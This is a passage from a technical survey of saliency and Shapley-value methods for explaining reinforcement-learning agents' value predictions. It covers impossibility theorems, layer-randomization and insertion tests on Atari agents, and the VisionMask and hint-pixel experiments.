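Ruggeri and colleagues tested the explainer on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel and get stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the explainer predicted that the taxi would pick up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps. With 9 units, it predicted a trip to the gas station first and a pickup from about step 18. The world was small enough to calculate the true probabilities exactly, so they could be compared with the predictions for every state that came up in 10,000 episodes. The mean squared errors correspond to typical errors of 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, but the largest errors reached 28 points for actions the taxi would choose and 78 points for actions it would not. Errors for the rejected actions matter because the method is meant to explain why the agent preferred one action to another.

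The explainer also stops after a fixed number of steps, H. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the part of the value it leaves out can be as large as γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and H = 30, that is 74 out of a largest possible value of 100. Temporal reward decomposition avoids this gap by keeping the remainder in its last entry.

Ruggeri and colleagues' test measures how accurately an explainer predicts what will happen, not how faithfully it explains the agent's Q-value. If the taxi's Q-value were too high because the agent failed to account for traffic, an accurate explainer would still predict the delays and the empty tank, so it would misrepresent the agent's value prediction. Adding up the explainer's predicted rewards, discounted over a long enough horizon, and comparing the total with the agent's Q-value would reveal the mismatch.

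## What theory says an attribution of value can show

The methods described so far split a value prediction by different rules. One way to choose a rule is to list the conditions a fair split must meet and look for a formula that meets them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley did this in 1953 for players who earn a payoff together. In an attribution, the players are the input features and the payoff is the network's prediction.

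### Shapley values

Let v(C) be the payoff with only the features in the set C known. This v is called the characteristic function. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out feature i. Imagine revealing the features one at a time. The Shapley value is the average change in the payoff at the moment feature i appears, over all possible orders. With two features there are only two orders:

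φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

A dice game from *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) shows the calculation. The agent may re-roll either of two dice, both or neither. After each move the game ends with probability one half, and the agent then earns 1 point if the dice add up to 10 or more. Suppose they show 3 and 6. The predicted return is 0.67 with both dice known, 0.45 with only the 3 known, 0.90 with only the 6 known and 0.66 with neither known. The Shapley values are

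- for the 3: ½(0.45 − 0.66) + ½(0.67 − 0.90) = −0.22
- for the 6: ½(0.90 − 0.66) + ½(0.67 − 0.45) = 0.23

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the payoff with everything known minus the payoff with nothing known, here 0.67 − 0.66 = 0.01. Integrated gradients have the same property under the name completeness.
- **Linearity:** if a payoff is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
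- **Symmetry:** two features get the same score if adding either one to any set of other features has the same effect.
- **Nullity:** a feature that never changes the payoff gets zero.

Linearity is useful for agents that choose actions by Q-value. Subtracting the Shapley values for Q(right) from those for Q(left) gives the Shapley values for Q(left) − Q(right), the gap that determines which of the two actions the agent chooses. The scores of Greydanus and colleagues lack this property because they are squared.

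The proof assumes a given characteristic function. The axioms don't determine what "the prediction with only the 3 known" means for a network that always receives both dice, so someone has to define it.

### Behavior, outcome and prediction

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, had already objected that researchers were applying Shapley values to agents' value functions without working out what the scores meant. Their framework, SVERL, separates what the agent does, what return it achieves and what return it expects. Each has its own characteristic function for a state s and a set C of known features:

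- **Behavior:** π_C(a) = E[π(a|S) | S_C = s_C]. This is the probability of action a, averaged over the states that match s on the known features.
- **Outcome:** E[G₀ | s₀ = s], where the agent picks its action in state s according to π_C and follows its normal policy in every other state.
- **Prediction:** E[V̂(S) | S_C = s_C]. This is the agent's value prediction V̂, averaged over the matching states.

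The averages weight each state by how often the agent visits it. A value saliency map corresponds to the third function, because hiding a feature in that function changes the predicted value but never the agent's action.

A gridworld from the 2023 paper shows how prediction and outcome can differ. It has four squares in two rows, with a goal above each column. Every move costs 1 point and reaching a goal earns 10, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top. The best move is always north, and the agent visits all four squares equally often. In the bottom left square, the coordinates x and y give these results:

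| Known features | Predicted return | Return achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 8 |
| x | 8.5 | 8 |
| y | 8 | 8 |
| x and y | 8 | 8 |
| **Shapley value of x** | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of y** | −0.5 | 0 |

Knowing y lowers the forecast because it shows that the goal is two moves away instead of one. This knowledge does not affect the return the agent achieves, since an agent that knew neither coordinate would still go north.

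Beechey and colleagues studied a perfect tic-tac-toe agent whose opponent never lets it win, so every game ends in a draw and the predicted return is 0 in every position. All the Shapley values for the prediction are therefore zero, even when the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent must block. Shapley values for the outcome, by contrast, give those two marks credit, because an agent that could not see them might lose. The zero values are faithful to the prediction, but they don't show which squares matter to the agent's play.

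Behavior can differ from both. In another of their examples, a vehicle follows road signs past two junctions. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. Direction and distance get equal scores, so the table gives one number for each:

| What the score explains | First sign | Second sign |
|---|---|---|
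| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return achieved | 0 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction both roads are equally long, so the sign affects which road the vehicle takes but not its return. At the second junction, a vehicle that turned at random would average 4 points instead of 9.

In the dice game, by contrast, Beechey and colleagues found that, for every roll, a die lowers the prediction exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. They suggest that value attributions might one day help agents choose actions, but the gridworld and tic-tac-toe examples show that this would not work everywhere.

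### What replaces a missing feature

In the road-sign example, distance gets as much credit as direction. Suppose the vehicle's value network in fact reads only the direction, and outputs 9 for left and 8 for right. There are three common ways to fill in a missing feature:

- **Conditional:** draw it from visited states that match the known features, as SVERL does.
- **Independent:** draw it from all visited states, whatever the known features are.
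- **Fixed baseline:** always use the same value. In this example, the baseline is the first sign.

For the second sign, they give different Shapley values:

| Filling | v(none) | v(direction) | v(distance) | v(both) | Score of direction | Score of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independent | 8.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

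Conditional filling gives half the credit to the distance on the sign, even though the network never uses it. The vehicle sees "2 miles" only on a sign that points left, so the distance indicates the direction. The score measures how much information a feature carries about the prediction, whether or not the network uses that feature.

The other two methods avoid this error, but they query the network on a sign that points right and shows 2 miles, which the vehicle never encounters. Suppose a second network outputs 20 for that sign and matches the first on every other sign. Independent filling now gives direction −2.5 and distance 3, and the fixed baseline gives −5 and 6. The conditional scores stay at 0.25 each. Both networks make the same predictions on every real sign, so the scores change only because of an input that never occurs in play.

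Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional filling because they consider an agent's responses to impossible states uninterpretable. But independent filling or a baseline is better suited to finding out whether the network uses the score counter. Sarpong and Commey note that conditional and independent filling agree only when the features are statistically independent, and the pixels of a game screen are far from independent. The widely used SHAP software fills features independently, and Beechey and colleagues say that earlier studies of agents used it without discussing this choice.

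With conditional scores, each feature's contribution to the prediction also averages to zero over the states the agent visits. This is because averaging a conditional expectation over those states gives the overall average, whichever features are known. In the gridworld, for example, y gets −0.5 in the bottom row and +0.5 in the top row. Averaging signed maps over a long recording therefore cannot show which features matter most.

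### Computing Shapley values for larger agents

An exact calculation needs v(C) for all 2ⁿ sets of features, and each v(C) is an average over states. Beechey and colleagues describe a small version of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as close to the practical limit. Multiplying its 2¹⁶ sets by the number of states gives about 11 billion terms. An 80 × 80 frame has 6,400 pixels, so an exact calculation with each pixel as a feature is infeasible.

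In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained two networks to approximate the scores instead. The first receives a state with some features replaced by a value that never occurs, and learns to predict the agent's output for the complete state. Many states look the same with those features hidden, so its best prediction is the average output over those states, which is the conditional v(C). The second network outputs a score for every feature at once. Its training pushes the scores of the features in each set C to add up to v(C) − v(∅), and a final correction makes the total over all features exact.

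On a tiny version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, explanations of outcomes reached a mean squared error below 0.01. The typical error was therefore less than 0.1 in a game where each wrong guess loses 1 point, which is accurate enough to find the main features but perhaps not to rank minor ones. Explanations of predictions were trained alongside an agent that was still learning. Their errors jumped when the agent's policy changed quickly, unless the explanation network received at least ten updates for each of the agent's.

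In versions of the game with 24 to 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second needed 0.7 to 0.8 million. The number of updates barely rose with the size of the game. But nobody can calculate the exact scores for these versions, and the second network's low training error shows only that it learned to match the first. Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the first network with a single randomly drawn matching state per update. On the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact values of v(C).

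These results concern symbols on a game board. The paper notes that in large continuous state spaces, an agent's recorded experience covers the possible states only sparsely. An image-based agent may never see two frames that match on half their pixels, so conditional filling would need another model to generate the missing pixels, and that model's errors would affect the saliency map.

### What a score implies about changing the input

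*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, a positive score doesn't reliably mean that more of the feature would raise the prediction, and a zero score doesn't reliably mean that the feature makes no difference, though people often read scores this way.

The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP with independent filling. If there are several baseline inputs, completeness uses the network's average prediction over them. Linearity has a narrower meaning here than in Shapley's axiom. If the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score must depend only on that feature's function.

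Consider a taxi whose fuel gauge reads 0.5, and suppose nothing else affects the predicted return. With an empty tank as the baseline, completeness forces the gauge's score to be V(0.5) − V(0). Here are four possible networks:

| Network | V(0) | V(0.4) | V(0.5) | V(0.6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | −5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

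A little more fuel raises network A's prediction, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged, yet all three get a score of zero. Networks A and D respond identically to small changes in fuel but get different scores. The score correctly compares half a tank with an empty one, but it does not show how the prediction changes near half a tank.

The general theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes being considered. Second, the class of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any behavior of interest inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Under these assumptions, for any local behavior and any score, some network in the class shows that behavior while the feature receives that score.

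No test based only on the scores can therefore reliably tell two local behaviors apart. If a test is right at least 70 percent of the time about every network that behaves one way, it is right at most 30 percent of the time about some network that behaves the other way. Ignoring the scores and guessing the first behavior 70 percent of the time would do just as well.

The theorem allows any real-valued output, not only a classifier's, so it covers V and lists of Q-values. Ordinary ReLU value networks of reasonable size are rich enough for it to apply. Pixel brightness comes in discrete steps, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for inputs with more than a few possible values. The network also accepts any number between those steps.

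The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME or hiding one patch at a time, because these methods are not both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does reveal sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. They leave Shapley values with conditional filling, the kind SVERL uses, to future work. The proof does not carry over directly to these values. In the road-sign example, distance got a score of 0.25 although its own function was zero, which violates the theorem's linearity condition. This is not an advantage of conditional filling, since changing the distance would not have changed the prediction.

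A more serious objection is that the theorem concerns the worst network in a class, and training might never produce networks like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this partly with a very simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with suitable baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs for 25 to 50 percent of the functions. For example, if a = 1, n = 2 and the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the score is −0.6 even though raising x raises the output.

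They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with the effects of changing a feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. None of the networks was a game-playing agent, and the image tests treated single pixels as features. A score for a whole ball or enemy might be more informative, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

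Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features separately can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. In the earlier room with two exits, a single score for the pair could record their joint effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose one vehicle's network uses only the direction on each sign, another's uses only the distance, and both predict equally well. Any ranking that puts the same feature first for both vehicles is wrong about one of them. The proof limits claims about what agents trained on a game generally rely on, but it does not rule out a correct ranking for a particular agent.

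### Testing the change directly

The simplest way to find out what a change in the input does is to make the change and run the network. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the taxi's prediction can change by at most 100 per unit on the fuel gauge. Eleven readings spaced 0.01 apart cover a range of 0.1, and every point in that range is within 0.005 of a tested one. The prediction at any point in the range therefore differs from the prediction at the nearest tested point by at most 0.5.

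The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In an example with 10 pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it would take about 20,000 runs to test whether a 5 percent change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1 percent. The test would raise no false alarms and catch over 90 percent of real effects. A researcher who only wants to know what happens when the ball disappears needs two runs, one with the ball and one without, but still has to decide what to draw in its place.

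## Tests on the frozen network

Changing the input and running the network is also the basic way to check a saliency map. The network is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed after training, so any change in its output comes from the change in the input. A related test keeps the input fixed and scrambles the weights in a copy of the network to see whether the map changes.

### Randomizing the layers

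A map of a value prediction should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this requirement into a test for image classifiers in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. It has four steps:

1. Compute the map of a frame with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and map the same frame again.
3. Randomize the layer below as well, make another map, and continue down to the first layer.
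4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A map that barely changes cannot be describing what the network learned.

Huber and colleagues ran this test on deep Q-networks for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with one agent per game and 1,000 states from each. They compared five perturbation methods: occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They measured how similar the maps were in pixel rankings, local structure and edge directions. They also compared the negative of each new map with the original and kept the higher similarity, because a map with all its signs flipped still marks the same pixels.

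Pairs of randomly generated saliency maps had an average similarity below 0.04 on every measure. A method that produced only noise would therefore pass the test, so Huber and colleagues use it only to find methods that do not work at all.

Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept much the same edges after randomization, probably because LIME divides a frame into the same regions whatever the weights are, but the scores inside those regions changed.

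The blur method had a more serious problem, because its maps stayed fairly similar even when the output layer, which turns the network's features into Q-values, was random. In a DQN, the method scores each patch by adding up the squared changes in all the Q-values. To find the cause of the problem, Huber and colleagues replaced the blur with black circles, which made little difference. They also tried scoring each patch by the fall in the chosen action's Q-value, which made the maps depend far more on the output layer. They concluded that the original score measures a general disturbance across the outputs instead of an effect on the chosen action.

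### Can a critic's map have the same problem?

A critic has only one output, so its score cannot mix actions. But the change that fixed the problem removed both the squaring and the other actions, and squaring alone can make a map less sensitive to the output weights.

Let Δh be the change in the last hidden layer when someone blurs a patch, and let w be the critic's output weights. The prediction changes by w·Δh, so the patch's value score is ½(w·Δh)². If random weights with mean 0 and variance σ² replace w, the average score is

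½σ²‖Δh‖²

This depends only on how much the patch disturbs the hidden layer. Patches that disturb it a lot tend to be bright under any weights, and patches that leave it unchanged are always dark. Here is an example with two hidden units:

| Blurred patch | Δh | Change in V, w = (1, 2) | Score | Change in V, w = (−2, 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (4, 0) | 4 | 8 | −8 | 32 |
| Score counter | (0, 4) | 8 | 32 | 4 | 8 |
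| Wall | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.045 | −0.1 | 0.005 |

Both squared maps show a bright ball and a bright counter against a dark wall, and they differ only in whether the ball or the counter is brighter. The signed changes also differ in the direction of the ball's effect.

The score varies less, relative to its mean, when it combines more outputs. With k outputs and normally distributed random weights, its standard deviation is √(2/k) times its mean, which is 141 percent for one output and 47 percent for nine. A critic's squared map should therefore depend on the output weights more than a nine-action map does, though it can still be partly insensitive to them. This prediction comes from calculation alone, because the DQNs in the benchmark had no critic. A researcher could test a real critic by randomizing only its output layer and comparing both the squared and the signed maps.

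### Judging gradient maps by eye

Adebayo and colleagues' best-known finding is that guided backpropagation's maps for image classifiers hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network.

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, dispute that this applies to game-playing agents. They made saliency maps for DQN-type and actor-critic agents on Breakout and Seaquest, and found that plain gradients were noisy while guided backpropagation gave the clearest and steadiest maps. They judged the maps by eye, which cannot settle the question because an edge detector would also highlight the ball, the fish and the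 divers.

Some of Rosynski and colleagues' observations are better evidence that the maps depend on the network. In Breakout, the value stream's map put more weight on the top of the wall, where a breakthrough earns many points, and the advantage stream's map put slightly more on the paddle. An edge detector would give the same map for both streams. While building another agent, they also saw strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream and traced them to two programming errors in that stream. The errors had not been apparent from the agent's scores, which exceeded 3,000 points. The maps evidently depended on the network to some extent, but only a randomization test would show how much.

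In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. One agent never learned to surface, yet its value stream's map highlighted the oxygen bar when the tank was empty. The value prediction can depend on the bar without the policy using it. Rosynski and colleagues also expected Grad-CAM, applied to the chosen action, to highlight the particular fish the agent was avoiding or shooting at, but they found no visible relation between its maps and the actions.

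### The same frames throughout training

Training changes a network's weights less drastically than randomization does. As agents trained, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tracked saliency on a fixed set of 50 inputs for each game, so any change in the maps had to come from the weights. It summed the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation gave to each object, for ten agents trained with each of four algorithms.

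In Breakout, relevance soon shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle for all four types of agent. By the end, DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, had about 60 percent of the relevance on the bricks, while the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO had about 20 percent. Changing the bricks' color then eliminated nearly all the reward for DQN and QR-DQN but barely affected A2C and PPO. Recoloring the score display and a wall had no measurable effect on any of the four.

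DQNs with smaller replay buffers, which store the past experience they train on, put as little as 25 percent of the relevance on the bricks and coped better with the new color. The same contrast between algorithms appeared with gradients, SmoothGrad and a blur method. These results are good evidence that the totals for each object reflect what the agents rely on, but they provide little evidence about individual pixels.

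However, this evidence concerns the agents' behavior rather than their value predictions. In A2C and PPO, the researchers traced relevance through the layer that feeds both the actor and the critic, so the relevance totals are not specific to the value prediction. In the color test, they recorded only reward. A PPO critic could depend heavily on the bricks' color without any loss of reward, because the trained agent does not use the critic to choose actions. Recording V on the recolored frames would show whether the critic depends on color.

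### Uncovering a hidden frame

The randomization test cannot show whether a map marks the right pixels. An insertion test comes closer:

1. Cover the whole frame, for example with black.
2. Rank the pixels by the map's scores and uncover the highest-ranked ones.
3. Run the network and record the output.
4. Uncover the next group and repeat until the whole frame is visible.

The output should rise quickly if the top-ranked pixels are the ones that support it. The score is the area under the curve, or the average output over all the steps.

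Huber and colleagues uncovered the benchmark's 84 × 84-pixel frames 84 pixels at a time, so each test took 84 steps. They recorded the Q-value of the chosen action, which equals the state's value for an agent that always takes the best action, and the chosen action's advantage, estimated as Q(x, a) minus the average of all the Q-values. They divided the Q-value by its value for the complete frame, because Q-values in Ms. Pac-Man ranged from about 1 to about 50 and a few states would otherwise have dominated the average. With this scaling, a curve that reached its final level at once and stayed there would score 1. They left the advantage on its original scale, so scores for Q and for advantage are not comparable.

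Each test was run twice, once with black covering the hidden pixels and once with random noise. Randomly generated saliency maps provided a baseline. Before the comparison, 4,918 combinations of settings were tried. Of those that took no more than three seconds per map, the ones that did best on the insertion test were chosen. The benchmark therefore compares methods that were all tuned to do well on it.

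These are the average scores with black covering:

| Output and game | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Best LIME | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Q, Breakout | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Q, Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Q, Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
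| Advantage, Ms. Pac-Man | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, Breakout | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Advantage, Frostbite | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Advantage, Space Invaders | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

How good a saliency map is depends on which output it is meant to explain. SARFA had the highest score for advantage in every game except Breakout, but it did only moderately well for Q, where Occlusion and LIME led.

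The maps showed the same difference. In the Ms. Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues examined, SARFA never marked the displayed score, while the other methods often did. SARFA's formula should produce this result if the network uses the score mainly to predict value, as in the paddle game.

### When the covering changes

The same maps did much worse when the covering was random noise. On Frostbite, occlusion's score for Q fell from 5.65 to 0.56, while the score for random maps rose from 0.51 to 0.88. For advantage, random maps beat all the original methods on both Frostbite and Space Invaders.

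Huber and colleagues suspected a mismatch, because their occlusion and SARFA maps had themselves used black patches. They made new maps with gray occlusion and with a blurred version of SARFA, and repeated the tests with noise:

| Game | Q: black occlusion | Q: gray occlusion | Q: random maps | Advantage: black SARFA | Advantage: blurred SARFA | Advantage: random maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
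| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | −0.72 | −0.83 | −2.21 | −0.92 | −0.40 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | −0.70 | 0.07 | −1.10 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

Gray occlusion now did well on Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, but with black covering its scores fell to 0.50 and 0.32, no better than random maps. Noise averages out to gray over a small area, so the network's filters may respond similarly to both. RISE came closest to working under all conditions, but it scored well below the methods that matched the test's covering.

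A black-patch map can therefore be faithful to how this network responds to blackening and still be nearly useless for predicting how it responds to noise. Because Ms. Pac-Man's background is black, covering an object with a black patch comes closer to showing what would happen if the object were absent, which is what most people want to know. Even so, some agents predicted a higher value for a completely covered screen than for the real one, and some negative scores come from large negative predictions for covered screens.

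The results also come from one trained agent per game, and DQNs play two of the four games (Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man) badly. Scores varied especially widely in Breakout, where LIME's score of 7.48 had a standard deviation of 9.6 across states.

### Scores above 1

A score of 5.65 is strange for a test of recovery, because it means the partly covered frames had a predicted value, averaged over the test, more than five times that of the real frame. This may be partly because the images were unfamiliar, but the test also favors maps that keep the sign of each effect.

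Suppose an agent predicts a value of 12 for a black screen. A bonus item adds 4 and an enemy subtracts 6, so the agent predicts 10 for the full frame. A signed map ranks the bonus item first. Uncovering the item and then the enemy gives predictions of 16 and 10, which average 13. Dividing this average by the full-frame prediction gives a score of 1.3. A squared map ranks the enemy first because it has the larger effect. The predictions are then 6 and 10, which average 8 and give a score of 0.8.

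The squared map correctly identifies which object affects the prediction more, yet it gets the lower score. This may explain part of the blur method's poor results for Q. When a map explains why a classifier chose a class, a rise in the output for that class counts in the map's favor. But features that lower a value prediction are as much a part of its explanation as features that raise it.

### Explanations trained for the test

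Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025), trained a network called VisionMask to produce the maps. It takes a frame and outputs one mask for each action. Each mask keeps some pixels and replaces the rest with background. Training rewards the chosen action's mask if the frozen agent still chooses that action when it sees only the kept pixels. Training also encourages masks that leave the agent indifferent between actions when it sees only the removed pixels, and it penalizes large masks.

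VisionMask thus explains actions rather than values. Across six environments, the agent chose its original action on 87.8 to 99.6 percent of the masked frames. In Super Mario Bros. it did so on 95.9 percent, against 16.9 percent for both the blur method and SARFA. VisionMask also had the best insertion score in every environment, though its lead over the next best method ranged from large in Super Mario Bros. (67.6 against 49.0) to tiny in a driving simulator (25.8 against 25.6). The deletion test removes the top-ranked pixels first, and a faster fall in the agent's output gives a better score. VisionMask scored best on this test in all but one environment.

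High scores are less surprising when the training objective closely resembles the test, as with StateMask's replays. Because VisionMask learns by passing gradients through the agent, it also risks finding patterns of visible and covered pixels that trigger the right action even if those pixels did not determine the action in the full frame.

The choice of covering mattered here too, and the insertion and deletion tests favored different versions of the same method. In Super Mario Bros., filling the masked pixels with the game's background gave an insertion score of 67.5, compared with 51.7 for black. On deletion, where lower is better, black scored better, with 16.8 compared with 20.4 for the background.

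Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained an explainer for image classifiers directly on the insertion score. It had the highest average faithfulness, 0.494 against 0.294 for plain gradients, but ranked fifth on one of the four classifiers. Both methods passed the randomization test, with correlations of 0.051 and 0.075 between the original and randomized maps, so that test did not separate them. On one classifier, they compared zeros, noise and blur as coverings. The choice changed the scores of the three methods but not their order, so a change of covering does not always reverse a ranking as it did for the Atari agents.

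Møller and colleagues also point out that any single ranking of pixels relies on the assumption that the best set of three features contains the best set of two, and so on, which they consider arguably unrealistic for many models. Suppose a bonus item adds 1 to a predicted return, while a key and a door add 5 together but nothing separately. The best single feature is the bonus item, but the best pair is the key and the door, so no single ranking can give the best set at both sizes.

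In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps could reproduce a DQN's actions. They made a map for each action and counted each feature as a vote for the action whose map scored it highest. Agreement is the share of states in which the action with the most votes matches the one the agent took. Perturbation methods reproduced the actions better than gradient methods did.

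The vote also uses knowledge of the game. In Pac-Man, it gives more weight to features near the agent, because distant food often had high scores that seemed irrelevant to the next move. This correction would be a mistake in a saliency map of value predictions, which can properly depend on distant food because it is part of the reward still to come.

### What a good score establishes

Two measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders without either being wrong, because the general idea of faithfulness leaves three choices open. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight published measures in a common form. Each measure has to specify which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results.

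In the earlier example of a room with two exits, the prediction is 1 if at least one exit is visible. If the room also contains a bonus item worth 0.4, V is 1.4 when everything is visible. The most important feature is the first exit according to one explanation and the bonus item according to another.

| Feature named | V with only this feature visible | V with only this feature hidden |
|---|---|---|
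| First exit | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Bonus item | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The exit scores higher than the bonus item on a measure that keeps only the named feature, such as an insertion test, because the exit alone preserves most of the prediction. If the measure instead removes only the named feature, as a deletion test does, the bonus item scores higher, because removing the exit changes nothing.

The choice of comparisons can also reverse a ranking. A measure called infidelity adds up the scores of whatever features someone hides, compares the total with the actual fall in the prediction, and averages the squared error. Take the room without the bonus item. Integrated gradients give each exit 0.5, and occlusion gives each exit 0. If the test hides one exit, the prediction does not fall, so the squared errors are 0.25 and 0. If it hides both, the prediction falls by 1, and the errors are 0 and 1. When the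 test hides both exits with probability p and otherwise one, the average errors are

- integrated gradients: 0.25(1 − p)
- occlusion: p

Integrated gradients do better than occlusion if the test hides both exits more than a fifth of the time, and worse if it hides both less often.

A good insertion score for a value map therefore shows only that the network's prediction rises quickly when someone uncovers this particular frame in this order, starting from this covering. It does not show that removing the top-ranked pixels would lower the prediction, or that the map's scores correctly measure the size of each pixel's effect. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine which measure to use.

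They also limit their analysis to outputs where a higher number means more support for the result being explained. They note that for other predicted quantities, someone would first have to decide which changes count in the explanation's favor. A value prediction is such a quantity. In the example with the enemy and the bonus item, measuring the distance from the original prediction of 10 would reverse the result, because uncovering the enemy first gives 6, which is closer to 10 than the 16 from uncovering the bonus item first. Infidelity avoids this problem by checking the direction and size of each change, but it still depends on what covers the hidden pixels.

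### Agreement with people

Another way to evaluate maps is to compare them with human judgment. Puri and colleagues recorded which pieces chess experts considered important in a set of puzzles and checked whether SARFA and other methods marked the same ones. Huber and colleagues point out that this measures whether the maps match human reasoning, not the agent's.

For maps of value, the comparison can favor the wrong map. In the earlier chess position, an expert explaining the bishop move would leave out White's own queen. A map of the engine's evaluation that correctly included the queen would therefore score lower.

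Comparisons with eye movements have the same limitation. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2021 study by Sihang Guo, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues. They found that perturbation maps of PPO agents on Atari games grew more similar to human gaze during training, and that greater similarity was associated with better play. Good players, human or not, may well depend on the same objects. But the similarity cannot validate the maps, because a faithful map of an agent with an unusual strategy, or of a critic that relied on the score counter, should look nothing like human gaze.

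Asking people whether a map helps provides even weaker evidence. Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine examples of VisionMask's maps, and more than 89 percent found them helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. The participants saw only what the maps highlighted and what the agent did, so they could not tell whether the highlighted pixels had caused the action.

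## Experiments that change the game

Someone who sees a saliency map highlight a gap in the Breakout wall may conclude that the agent recognizes tunnels. If so, the agent should also recognize them in frames nobody has mapped yet, such as one with the gap in a different place. Researchers can create such frames by changing the game, then check whether the agent responds as expected.

### Hint pixels

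Greydanus and colleagues added a hint to each frame, so they knew in advance what the maps should highlight. The hint was a pattern of pixels at the top of the screen that encoded a strong "expert" agent's most probable action. New agents then learned to predict the expert's actions from these frames. Control agents learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to rely on the game itself.

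After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the hint-trained agents from the controls by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the two groups in all three games.

They also surveyed 31 students, who watched a hint-trained agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students judged which agent had the more robust strategy:

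| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-trained agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

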